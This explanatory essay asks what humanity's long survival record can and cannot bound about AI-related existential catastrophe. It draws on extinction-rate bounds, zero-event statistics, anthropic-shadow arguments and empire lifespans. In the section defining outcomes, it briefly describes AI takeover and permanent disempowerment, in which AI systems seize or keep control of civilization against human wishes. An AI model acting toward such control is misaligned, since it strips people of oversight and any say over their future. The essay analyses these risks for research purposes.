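# What humanity's survival record says, and does not say, about AI disempowerment and civilizational collapse

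## What does humanity's survival record limit, and what counts as an AI catastrophe?

Humans have survived on Earth for at least 200,000 years. Scientists have used this survival record to estimate how high the yearly risk of human extinction could plausibly be, and for natural causes it is probably below 1 in 87,000. People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about extinction, but also about futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of civilization, or live through its collapse and never rebuild it. The survival record is evidence about extinction. Whether it also limits the chance of those other outcomes is a separate question, though debates about AI often conflate the two.

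*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Zed, gives a short version of the argument from the record. Zed notes that insurers can hedge against risk because their tables rest on base rates, or how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The base rate for human extinction is zero, so Zed thinks any estimate of the existential threat from technology should also start from zero. Zed also gives three reasons to distrust forecasters who arrive at high numbers: experts tend to overestimate dangers from their own field, forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead, and most stories of AI doom need several doubtful assumptions to hold at once.

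Zed is right that a forecaster who ignores base rates has little evidence to work from, and the essay concedes that the past is a limited guide to the future. The starting probability can be close to zero but not exactly zero, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Zed's argument is weak where it moves from "extinction" to "existential threat". Zed mainly targets Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the extinction record is the right kind of evidence for assessing that prediction. But most researchers also use "existential" for outcomes other than extinction, which that record does not cover.

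People who take the danger seriously also fail to separate extinction from other existential catastrophes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, "p(doom)" (a person's own estimate of the chance that AI ends in existential catastrophe) generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization. Yet *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such estimates, treats them as probabilities of human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and then presented the answers as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six as a chance of extinction, although Ord meant it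 for existential catastrophe more broadly.

A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent may have disempowerment mostly in mind. The limit of about a tenth of a percent applies to natural extinction, which is a different event with different causes, so it doesn't make the forecast absurd.

### How the limit on extinction works

Nobody can count past human extinctions and divide by the years, because there have been none. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore asked which extinction rates would make 200,000 years of survival too lucky to believe. (The Ord of this paper is the same Ord who arrived at one in six.)

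Their starting point is a hazard rate: the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. They write it as μ and assume that it stays constant, an assumption that fits the fossil histories of many groups of species. If μ is constant, the probability that humanity survives for t years is

e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that μ were 1 in 10,000. Over 200,000 years the exponent would be −20, and the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. If μ were 1 in a million, the exponent would be −0.2 and the chance of survival about 82 percent. Humanity did survive, so the record fits the lower rate comfortably and the higher one very badly.

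Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors turn this into a limit by comparing each candidate rate with a baseline near zero, 1 in 100 million a year, under which 200,000 years of survival is almost certain. They choose a cutoff for the candidate's relative likelihood, which is the probability of that survival under the candidate rate divided by its probability under the baseline, and solve for the rate, μ. At a cutoff of 0.1, μ is ln(10) divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. At a cutoff of one in a million, μ is ln(1,000,000) divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. They hold with modest confidence that the true natural rate is below the first limit, and with near certainty that it is below the second. Over a century, the two limits amount to extinction risks of about 0.12 percent and 0.7 percent.

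Each of these figures is a survival-record bound, the highest extinction rate that remains plausible given the record. A longer record lowers the bound in proportion, and the authors repeat the calculation from several starting dates:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly rate at relative likelihood 0.1 | At 0.01 | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
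| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The bottom row gives the strictest bound, below 1 in 870,000 a year at a relative likelihood of 0.1, but it also needs the most care because the genus *Homo* has outlived several of its species. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The genus's two million years of survival are therefore weaker evidence about how long any single species in it is likely to last.

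Turning a relative likelihood into a probability that the true rate is that high requires a prior (a view of the rate held before looking at the record), and statisticians can reasonably dispute the prior, the unit of time and the assumption of a constant hazard. The calculation is still a solid limit on natural extinction, and the 200,000-year bounds agree with other evidence. Estimates of the typical extinction rate for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under either bound. Species of hominin, the human branch of the ape family, lasted a median of 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. The paper also tests whether the record misleads because only survivors can study it, and finds little distortion under the models it treats as plausible.

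### The risks that the authors exclude

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their result. They write that nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change could carry a far higher chance of extinction than the bound allows, and that the long record would not show it.

When the hazard rate changes over time, the formula limits only its average over the whole period. Suppose the annual chance of extinction was practically zero until a hundred years ago and has been 2 percent since. The average over 200,000 years would be 1 in 100,000, which is within the stricter of the two bounds. The chance of surviving the last century would be e^(−2), or about 14 percent. Survival would have been somewhat lucky, but its probability is above the 0.1 cutoff, so the bound does not exclude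 this scenario. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against a high rate that lasted for most of human history, but only weak evidence against one that began recently.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how quickly a new danger can exceed the limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in human extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit. The paper also lists biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) as possible dangers of future centuries. It advises caution before dismissing either, because the existential risks from nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible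 a century ago.

The bound on natural extinction risk is still useful for natural dangers that human activity makes worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now carries a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 must explain how modern conditions raised the natural risk by a factor of at least 14, or at least 870 on the strictest bound. This check doesn't work for AI, which has no natural baseline risk to multiply. The survival record contains no exposure to advanced AI systems that nobody has built yet, where exposure means the length of time, or number of cases, in which an event could have happened and been recorded.

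Forecasters describe the difficulty as one of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the one they are judging. In the survival record, the cases are the years humans have existed and the event is extinction. Other reference classes give different base rates. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, for instance, counts 51 catastrophes since 1500 and fits a curve to their severity. The curve implies that a catastrophe killing a tenth of the population happens about once in five centuries, which gives a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years. The method is as simple as Zed's, but it estimates the risk of mass death rather than extinction.

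AI makes the choice harder. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes human extinction from AI capturing humanity's available resources, and notes that it makes sense to measure some risks per year and others per event. If the danger comes mainly from a single step, such as the invention of a certain kind of system, the years before that step don't count as trials that humanity passed. An asteroid strike, by contrast, could have come in any of the last 200,000 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, observes that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or that have no precedent. The survival record can help to estimate the probability of the first kind, but it provides almost no evidence about the second.

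### Four outcomes

All this concerns extinction, which is one kind of existential catastrophe. The term also covers any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2002 definition as including both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a drastic, permanent curtailment of its potential. Ord defined existential catastrophe in 2020 as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the definition of extinction in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which was a world population below 5,000.

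Even that tournament definition is looser than the ordinary meaning of extinction, which is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki stress how much this requires. A disease that killed 99 percent of people would be the worst event in history but would leave around 80 million alive. People are widely scattered, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI system able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to reach everyone. If descendants or other successors carried on what people value, the end of *Homo sapiens* might not destroy humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that no such successors exist in their scenarios, and so count extinction as existential.

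Unrecoverable collapse is a worldwide breakdown of civilization after which people never rebuild it. This would happen if the 80 million survivors of the disease returned to farming villages and their descendants lived that way until humanity went extinct, without ever regaining industry or science. If the descendants built a new technological society after a thousand years, the collapse would have been terrible and very long, but recoverable. The new society would not have to resemble the old one, because Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether people can preserve or regain the capacities that a viable civilization needs. They set no numerical threshold, so people could disagree about borderline cases.

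In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes. For example, governments and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and incomes and health might improve as a result. Most people might later want to change course, only to find that no vote, law or strike will ever affect what the systems do. People who delegate decisions keep their influence as long as they have practical ways to challenge those decisions and take authority back. Disempowerment can also happen suddenly through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

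Lost potential is the difference between the future humanity gets and a much better one it could have had. It is an amount, whereas the other three outcomes are events, and it can be large even when none of them occurs. Suppose one government uses AI to make its rule permanently unchallengeable, and forbids most research and all dissent. People are still alive, civilization functions, and some humans are in charge, but humanity has lost most of its potential.

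People disagree more about the reverse case, in which AI systems hold all the power and run the world kindly and well. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will probably still call the loss of human control an existential catastrophe, while someone who judges a future by how well lives go in it may not. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the classification rests partly on such judgments. The loss of influence must be extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future, and people have to decide which forms of influence matter. A probability of "disempowerment" is therefore hard to interpret until the forecaster says how bad the resulting world would be.

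The outcomes can also occur together or lead to one another. A collapse could end in extinction if the villagers in the earlier example all died in an asteroid strike that an industrial society could have prevented. Civilization could recover from a collapse while humans remain permanently disempowered, if AI systems rebuilt it and gave the survivors no say in it.

Because of this overlap, adding the separate probabilities can overstate the chance that at least one of the outcomes happens. That chance is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum. An upper limit on the chance of extinction therefore sets no upper limit on the total. For example, using invented numbers, if extinction had a 0.1 percent chance this century and permanent disempowerment a 15 percent chance, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be at least 15 percent, and lowering the chance of extinction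 further would hardly change it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that multiplying the chance of a civilization-scale disaster by the chance of failing to recover from it leaves out gradual disempowerment, which may involve no disaster.

The definitions also require separate evidence that a collapse or loss of control would be permanent. Extinction is permanent by its nature, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither great severity nor failure to recover by a particular date shows that these other outcomes are. A forecaster who expects AI to cause enormous, permanent damage must therefore explain why people could never repair it.

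## Why does a limit on extinction not limit disasters that people survive?

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so an upper limit on the risk of extinction is not an upper limit on the total risk of existential catastrophe. A fire department that recorded only buildings that burned to the ground might count fewer than one a year. It could not conclude from this that fires are rare, because most fires never spread beyond one room.

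*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues in a terrible form that nobody can change. The limit drawn from humanity's survival record covers only extinction.

That bound works because long survival would be very unlikely if the extinction rate were high. But if a type of disaster wrecks civilization and always leaves survivors, the probability that someone is alive today is the same whether its hazard rate λ is one in a million or one in ten. The relative likelihood is therefore 1 for every value of λ. It never falls to the cutoff of 0.1, so humanity's survival sets no upper limit on λ.

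In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a world in which a large catastrophe has brought down civilization and ruined the environment. If people survived in that world for another 200,000 years, their survival record would be 400,000 years long, and the stricter bound on natural extinction would halve from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 174,000. The new bound would be correct, even though the catastrophe had destroyed most of humanity's potential 200,000 years earlier.

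In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that people can learn little about the risk of collapse from natural disasters by looking at 200,000 years of human survival, though he does not dispute that natural extinction is improbable. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the modern global version differs radically from everything before it. A hazard can stay constant while people become more vulnerable to it. Foragers could have lived through thousands of severe solar storms almost unharmed because they had no electricity, but a storm of the same strength today might disable power grids on several continents.

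Baum defines collapse as an event in which a population loses a large part of its cultural and technological development, whether or not its numbers fall sharply. A civilization could therefore collapse while most people stayed alive. Even a complete record of past population sizes would miss some collapses, and the survival record shows only that the number of people never reached zero.

### When a collapse ends in extinction

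A defender of the bound can reply that humanity's survival still indirectly limits how often collapses happen, because some collapses would lead to extinction. The survivors might not be able to grow enough food, or a second disaster might reach them while they were few and weak. If worldwide collapses were frequent, one of them should have ended in extinction by now.

This reply is correct, and its strength depends on how often a collapse kills everyone. Let worldwide collapses occur at the rate λ, and let q be the probability that any one of them ends in extinction. Extinctions through collapse then occur at the rate λ × q, and the probability that humanity survives t years is

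e^(−λqt)

Survival therefore limits only the product of λ and q. A collapse rate of 1 in 1,000 a year with q at 10 percent predicts survival exactly as well as a rate of 1 in 100 with q at 1 percent, because both give an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. A limit on λ alone requires other evidence about q.

The defender must also choose t. The full 200,000 years would be too generous, because for most of that time there were no states to fall. The first states appeared about 5,000 years ago. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, λ × q can be at most ln(10) divided by 5,000, or about 0.046 percent a year. Dividing by q gives the highest plausible rate of collapse, and 1 − e^(−100λ) converts that rate into a probability per century:

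| Chance that a collapse kills everyone (q) | Highest plausible yearly rate of collapse (λ) | Chance of a collapse within a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.046% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.092% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 37% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 99% |

The limit is strict only when q is close to 100 percent, meaning that nearly every collapse is also an extinction. For disasters that people usually survive, q is low and the limit almost disappears. Researchers disagree about the value of q, but a lower estimate cannot save the reply, because it makes the limit weaker.

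The calculation also favors the defender by assuming that people rebuild quickly enough after each collapse to be at risk of another, and that a fatal collapse soon kills everyone. If the last survivors took 2,000 years to die out, only a collapse in the first 3,000 of the 5,000 years could have caused extinction by now. With q at 10 percent, the limit would then rise from 37 percent a century to 54 percent.

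The reply is even weaker for permanent disempowerment. If a dictator or an AI system rules over people and keeps them alive, q is near zero, and when q is zero the survival record is consistent with any rate of disempowerment.

Some of these rates are far too high to fit the historical record. At 0.46 percent a year, we would expect about 23 worldwide collapses since the first states, and at 4.6 percent about 230. We know from ruins, written records and archaeology that there have been none. This is far better evidence about collapse than humanity's survival is.

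### Counting the years without a worldwide collapse

Survivors of a worldwide collapse would find abandoned cities on every inhabited continent, all from the same period. If one ruler had ever subjugated all of humanity, the subjects would have known, and their descendants would probably know too. Neither event has happened, which is evidence that neither happens very often.

Here the defender can use the fact that every unrecoverable worldwide collapse is also a worldwide collapse, so an upper limit on all worldwide collapses also limits the unrecoverable ones. Likewise, an upper limit on all subjugation, temporary or permanent, also limits permanent subjugation. These limits apply even though people cannot yet observe whether a collapse or subjugation is permanent.

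Medical researchers often face records without a single event. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the highest plausible rate of harm in a small trial where no patient suffers the harm. If n patients all escape it, the upper limit is

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the probability that all n patients would escape harm if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the formula with α at 0.10 gives a limit of 28 percent. The researchers can be 90 percent confident that the new rate is below 31 percent, which may justify a larger trial. They cannot infer that the treatment is safe. A treatment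 that damaged the hearing of one patient in four would still leave seven patients unharmed about 13 percent of the time. Carter and Woolson warn against reading "harmless" into a small trial without any harm.

If we count years instead of patients and set α to 0.10, this becomes the yearly limit ln(10)/t. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends checking any record with zero events for how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

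The record of worldwide collapse passes the check on thoroughness, since nobody could overlook a recent one. A gradual loss of human influence is harder to detect, because it has no obvious date and people could disagree about whether it had begun. The length of the record is a more serious problem. The right exposure depends on the danger, and for newer dangers it is short:

| Danger present since | Years without a worldwide collapse | Yearly limit at relative likelihood 0.1 | Limit per century |
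|---|---|---|---|
| The first states | 5,000 | 0.046% | 4.5% |
| The start of industry | 250 | 0.92% | 60% |
| The first nuclear weapons | 80 | 2.9% | 94% |
| AI more capable than humans | 0 | No limit | No limit |

The 5,000-year figure is a useful limit on dangers that have been roughly constant since the first states. Using Baum's 10,000 years of civilization would lower the limit to about 2.3 percent a century. But for most of those years the societies of the Americas had no contact with those of Europe and Asia, so no war could have brought them all down together. Survival through those years is evidence about the risk of a volcanic winter that ruins harvests everywhere, but not about the risk of nuclear war or of a failure that spreads through worldwide trade and communications.

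A limit of 94 percent a century for nuclear catastrophe means that 80 years without one are too few to rule out a rate that high. It is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and the true rate could be far lower. Baum estimates the rate itself as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without an event. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper, this gives about 0.4 percent a year, roughly a seventh of the upper limit for the same period.

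Neither formula can show whether something is dangerous. Baum's formula gives a 33 percent chance that a new kitchen appliance will destroy civilization in the next year if it has been on sale for one year without doing so. Anything new gets a high number because its record is short. The length of a record is little evidence about a danger that the record hardly covers, so the 94 percent limit does not prove that nuclear weapons are about to end civilization, any more than 200,000 years of survival proves that AI is safe.

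Researchers need other evidence to narrow the range. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Alfano, 2026) models civilization's survival under nuclear risk using documented close calls, and lets the hazard differ between the Cold War and the years after it. For periods when nuclear forces are on high alert, the model gives yearly hazards of roughly 0.1 to 2 percent. If these rates stayed constant for a century, the chance of disaster would be about 10 percent at the low end and 86 percent at the high end. The whole range of yearly hazards lies below the limit of 2.9 percent, so we cannot tell from the absence of a nuclear catastrophe which end is closer to the truth. Alfano calls the work a scenario analysis rather than a statistical estimate, because the evidence comes from a single civilization over about eighty years.

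For AI systems more capable than humans, there are no years without disaster to count. As n approaches zero, Carter and Woolson's limit rises to 100 percent, which is the same as having no limit. Even if today's systems already outperform people at enough tasks for the count to have begun, three years of exposure would still leave a limit of 54 percent a year. Those years would also be only indirect evidence about the risk from more capable systems built later.

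### Who is left to count the years

All these limits assume that the past is a fair sample of what could have happened. That assumption may be wrong because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some histories leave nobody able to study them. Extinction removes every observer, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has never gone extinct, whatever the true extinction rate. A collapse can leave millions of people alive but nobody able to date a ruin or calculate a relative likelihood. The people who do such calculations might therefore find a long stretch without collapse even if collapses were common.

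Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bound on extinction for this bias. They suggested defining "observerhood" as a species' ability to collect and analyze reliable data on its own survival. They then calculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans reached observerhood before dying out. The size of the bias depended on how they modeled the time it takes to reach observerhood.

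In the simplest model, observerhood arises by chance, with the same probability every year. The bias is small. Even if observerhood is extremely improbable in any given year, the stricter bound rises only from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observerhood to arise, so the species that reach it do so early. If a species faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year, and observerhood normally took a million years, the few lucky species to reach it would do so after about 1,000 years. A past of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence that the extinction rate was low.

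The bias becomes severe only when early observers are almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried one model in which observers become more likely to appear over time, and another in which humans must first complete several steps in order, such as language and then writing. The second model needs 16 steps to make a record of about 200,000 years typical under an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year. With that many steps, observers have less than a 0.02 percent chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years.

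The extreme case is a wait of exactly τ years that nothing can shorten. The likelihood of an extinction rate μ then becomes

e^(−μ(t−τ))

Only the years after τ count as evidence. If humans needed 195,000 of their 200,000 years to become observers, the remaining 5,000 would give a bound 40 times weaker. If they needed all 200,000, the exponent would be zero and the record would give no information about μ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because nearly every biological and cultural change involves some chance. They point out that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. These became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such changes can vary by more than 100,000 years.

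Their models deal with extinction, but the same formula applies to a society that needs centuries of unbroken science before anyone in it can ask how often civilizations collapse. If τ is 300 years, everyone who asks will find no worldwide collapse in the last 300 years, whatever the rate λ, so only the earlier years count as evidence. The 5,000-year record shrinks to 4,700 years, and its limit rises from 4.5 to 4.8 percent a century. The 250 years of industry and the 80 years of nuclear weapons fall entirely within the last 300 years, so their limits of 60 and 94 percent no longer apply. If this correction is right, it removes the part of the record most relevant to modern dangers.

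The effect is larger for collapses that nobody recovers from. Archaeologists today could find evidence of a collapse 3,000 years ago only if civilization had recovered enough to have archaeologists. For unrecoverable collapses, τ is therefore the whole time a society needs to get from its first states to modern science. If that always took 4,600 years, only 400 of the 5,000 years would count, and the limit would rise to 44 percent a century.

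A fixed wait is probably too rigid an assumption for societies as well. Libraries might survive a collapse, and people who could still read them might regain scientific methods in decades. If science instead arrived by chance at a constant rate, the limit on unrecoverable collapse could rise from 4.5 to at most about 7.5 percent a century. The right model may be between these two, because instruments and universities take generations to build. But both models leave out the years people needed before they could ask the question, and philosophers dispute whether that is right.

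### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the effect its best-known name. The anthropic shadow is the set of disasters that people cannot find in their recent past because those disasters would have prevented them from existing. For instance, geologists will never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometers wide hit the Earth within the last million years. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that this absence does not show that such asteroids are rare.

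Their basic model uses P, the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q, the probability that humans survive it. Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. They give such an eruption a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humans a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption with survivors, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. People exist at the end of 55 histories, and they find an eruption in their past in only 5 of those, or about 9 percent. The real chance of an eruption was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

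In general, the true probability exceeds the share of surviving histories that contain the catastrophe by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. For disasters that people survive, the factor is at or near 1. It is exactly 1, with no shadow, when Q is 100 percent, and about 1.06 when P is 50 percent and Q is 90 percent. As far as this survival bias goes, the record of survivable disasters is therefore more trustworthy than the record of extinctions, though it is often much shorter.

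The shadow returns if Q is the chance that science survives, not just people. If nine out of ten worldwide collapses left no one who could study the past, Q would be 10 percent and the factor would again be 5.5, even if every collapse left millions alive. Outside evidence could reduce the bias, and it exists for some natural hazards. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where the explosions don't threaten them, but nobody can count the collapses of civilizations on other planets.

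One popular version of the argument holds that surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing, because people could only have been born in a world that survived. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that survival is evidence under both SSA and SIA, two leading rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game of Russian roulette to test the intuition that survival is no evidence about risk. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000, the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again, either keeping the gun or switching. Players who plan to keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time. Players who plan to switch survive about once in 1,000 games, because they always face the dangerous gun once. The survivor should therefore keep the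 gun, and the only reason to do so is that survival is evidence that it is the safer one.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) explains the mistake in the original argument. The people in the volcano example know how often eruptions have happened and that none has killed everyone. Ćirković and colleagues correct the observed frequency for the fact that only survivors can observe it, but they don't count survival itself as evidence about the rate.

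A calculation with their numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. Suppose also that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survivors would be about four times as likely to find exactly one eruption if the chance were 1 in 2, as Ćirković and his co-authors would expect. But people would then have only a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all eleven periods, compared with 39 percent if the chance of an eruption were 1 in 11. Taken together, the evidence favors 1 in 11 by about 70 to 1, so the observed frequency was a good guide.

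Thomas applies the same criticism to the observerhood models. The likelihood e^(−μ(t−τ)) takes it for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, although lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humanity has survived t years and became an observer species within that time. Its probability is

P(observerhood by t, given survival to t) × e^(−μt)

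The probability of observerhood, given survival, does not depend on the extinction rate, μ. It multiplies the likelihood of every rate by the same number, so it cancels in any comparison of two rates, leaving the original, uncorrected formula. The same reasoning applies to collapse, because the chance that an unbroken civilization develops science by now does not depend on how often civilizations break. If Thomas is right, the 300 years of science need no subtraction, and the limits of 60 and 94 percent a century stand.

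This conclusion still depends on a choice that philosophers dispute. Thomas holds that people who know who and where they are should match their confidence to the known chances. Some rival theories start from a person who does not yet know which observer they are, and the two starting points can give different answers when a disaster changes the number of observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a way the shadow could return, but it requires a very large number of inhabited planets, and people must compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. It is unclear what "the same point" would mean for an alien species, and even less clear why other observers should be excluded.

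Thomas has the better argument, and survival of the nuclear age should count as evidence, though only weak evidence. If the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe that brings down civilization had been 1 percent since 1945, the probability of 80 years without one would be about 45 percent. At 5 percent a year it would be only about 2 percent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. But we can't use the record to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of nearly zero. The dispute makes no practical difference for AI more capable than humans, because there are no years of exposure and so no survival record to correct.

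## How often have states and empires ended?

States and empires have ended hundreds of times, so researchers can measure how long they lasted. For human extinction, they can only set an upper limit on the rate. In any given century, a state or empire had roughly a one-in-three chance of ending. But the endings in these datasets range from the ruin of a whole society to one family replacing another on the throne.

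### How long empires lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. He took their dates from tables by the political scientist Rein Taagepera and found a mean lifetime of about 220 years. The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution fairly well, which means that the chance of an empire lasting at least t years is

e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the mean lifetime. This is the same formula that gave humanity's chance of surviving for t years, with a hazard rate of 1/τ.

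If empires' lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the hazard rate is constant, so an old empire is as likely to fall next year as a young one. Similarly, restaurant glasses usually break because somebody drops them, rather than from wear, so a five-year-old glass is no more likely to break than a new one.

Arbesman's list of durations, which appears in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, shows the pattern. Of the 41 empires, 27 (66 percent) lasted at least a century. Of those 27, 18 (67 percent) lasted at least two centuries. Of those 18, ten (56 percent) lasted at least three, and six of those ten (60 percent) lasted at least four. If empires faced a constant risk of ending and had a mean lifetime of 220 years, about 63 percent would survive each additional century.

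Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last 5,000 years and found a mean lifetime of 298 years. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the median is about 69 percent of the mean, or 207 years in this case. The actual standard deviation was 310 years and the actual median was 210. A formal test showed no significant departure from the exponential curve (p = 0.71). Ciliberti notes that a high p-value doesn't prove that the curve is right. The test was also less likely to detect a departure because he had fitted the curve to the same lifetimes.

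Centuries of experience gave an empire no protection. Ciliberti explains this by noting that empires compete with neighbors who are adapting too, so nobody stays ahead for long. He also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank over roughly the last fifth of their lives. For many empires, then, neither age nor shrinking territory gave any warning of the end.

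### Do states become more fragile with age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that the risk of termination rose steeply over the first two centuries of a state's life and then leveled off. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The pattern appeared both in 324 states from the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), which existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain.

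On this account, a state aged 20 was safer than one aged 200, but a state aged 500 was in no more danger than one aged 250. By contrast, as Washington State University noted when it announced the study, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, which is why so few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few can last a very long time.

News reports have often mistaken the figure of two centuries for an average lifespan, as in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). It is the age at which a state's risk of ending stops rising. *Goliath's Curse* (2025), by Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, puts the mean lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of "mega-empires" larger than a million square kilometers at only 155.

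Sample size may explain part of the disagreement about aging. With only 41 empires, Arbesman could easily have missed a moderate rise in risk. He also found that the gamma and log-normal distributions, which both allow risk to change with age, fit his data better than the exponential. He kept the exponential because it is simpler, with only one parameter, so his result is a convenient approximation and not strong evidence against aging.

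Another likely cause is how each researcher dates beginnings and ends. Taagepera worked from graphs of territory over time. His later survey, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), defines an empire's duration as the time it spent above half of its peak size. If Arbesman's durations follow a similar rule, they start when an empire is already large. His data would then omit the early years, when Scheffer and his co-authors found the lowest risk.

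The period each study covers probably matters less. Arbesman's sample stops at 600 CE and Scheffer's at 1800, while Ciliberti includes twentieth-century empires. But the median duration in Taagepera's later survey, 130 years, did not change over 5,000 years. Scheffer and his co-authors also found similar patterns in Europe, China and the early civilizations of the Americas.

The apparent rise in risk as states age could partly come from gaps in the records. A kingdom that fell in 1500 BCE after five years may have left no trace, and if many such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were. The First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich are among the shortest-lived powers in Ciliberti's data. All three date from after 1800, when records are good, so they fall outside the period that Scheffer studied. Nobody knows how many short-lived ancient states are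 missing, so it is hard to say how much of the rise these gaps explain.

Dynasties tend to be short-lived because families die out or fight over the succession, but Scheffer and his co-authors still found the aging pattern when they removed dynasties from the data. Kemp describes this check in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), and adds that the team used both early and late estimates for disputed dates. However, the two databases are not fully independent, because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS.

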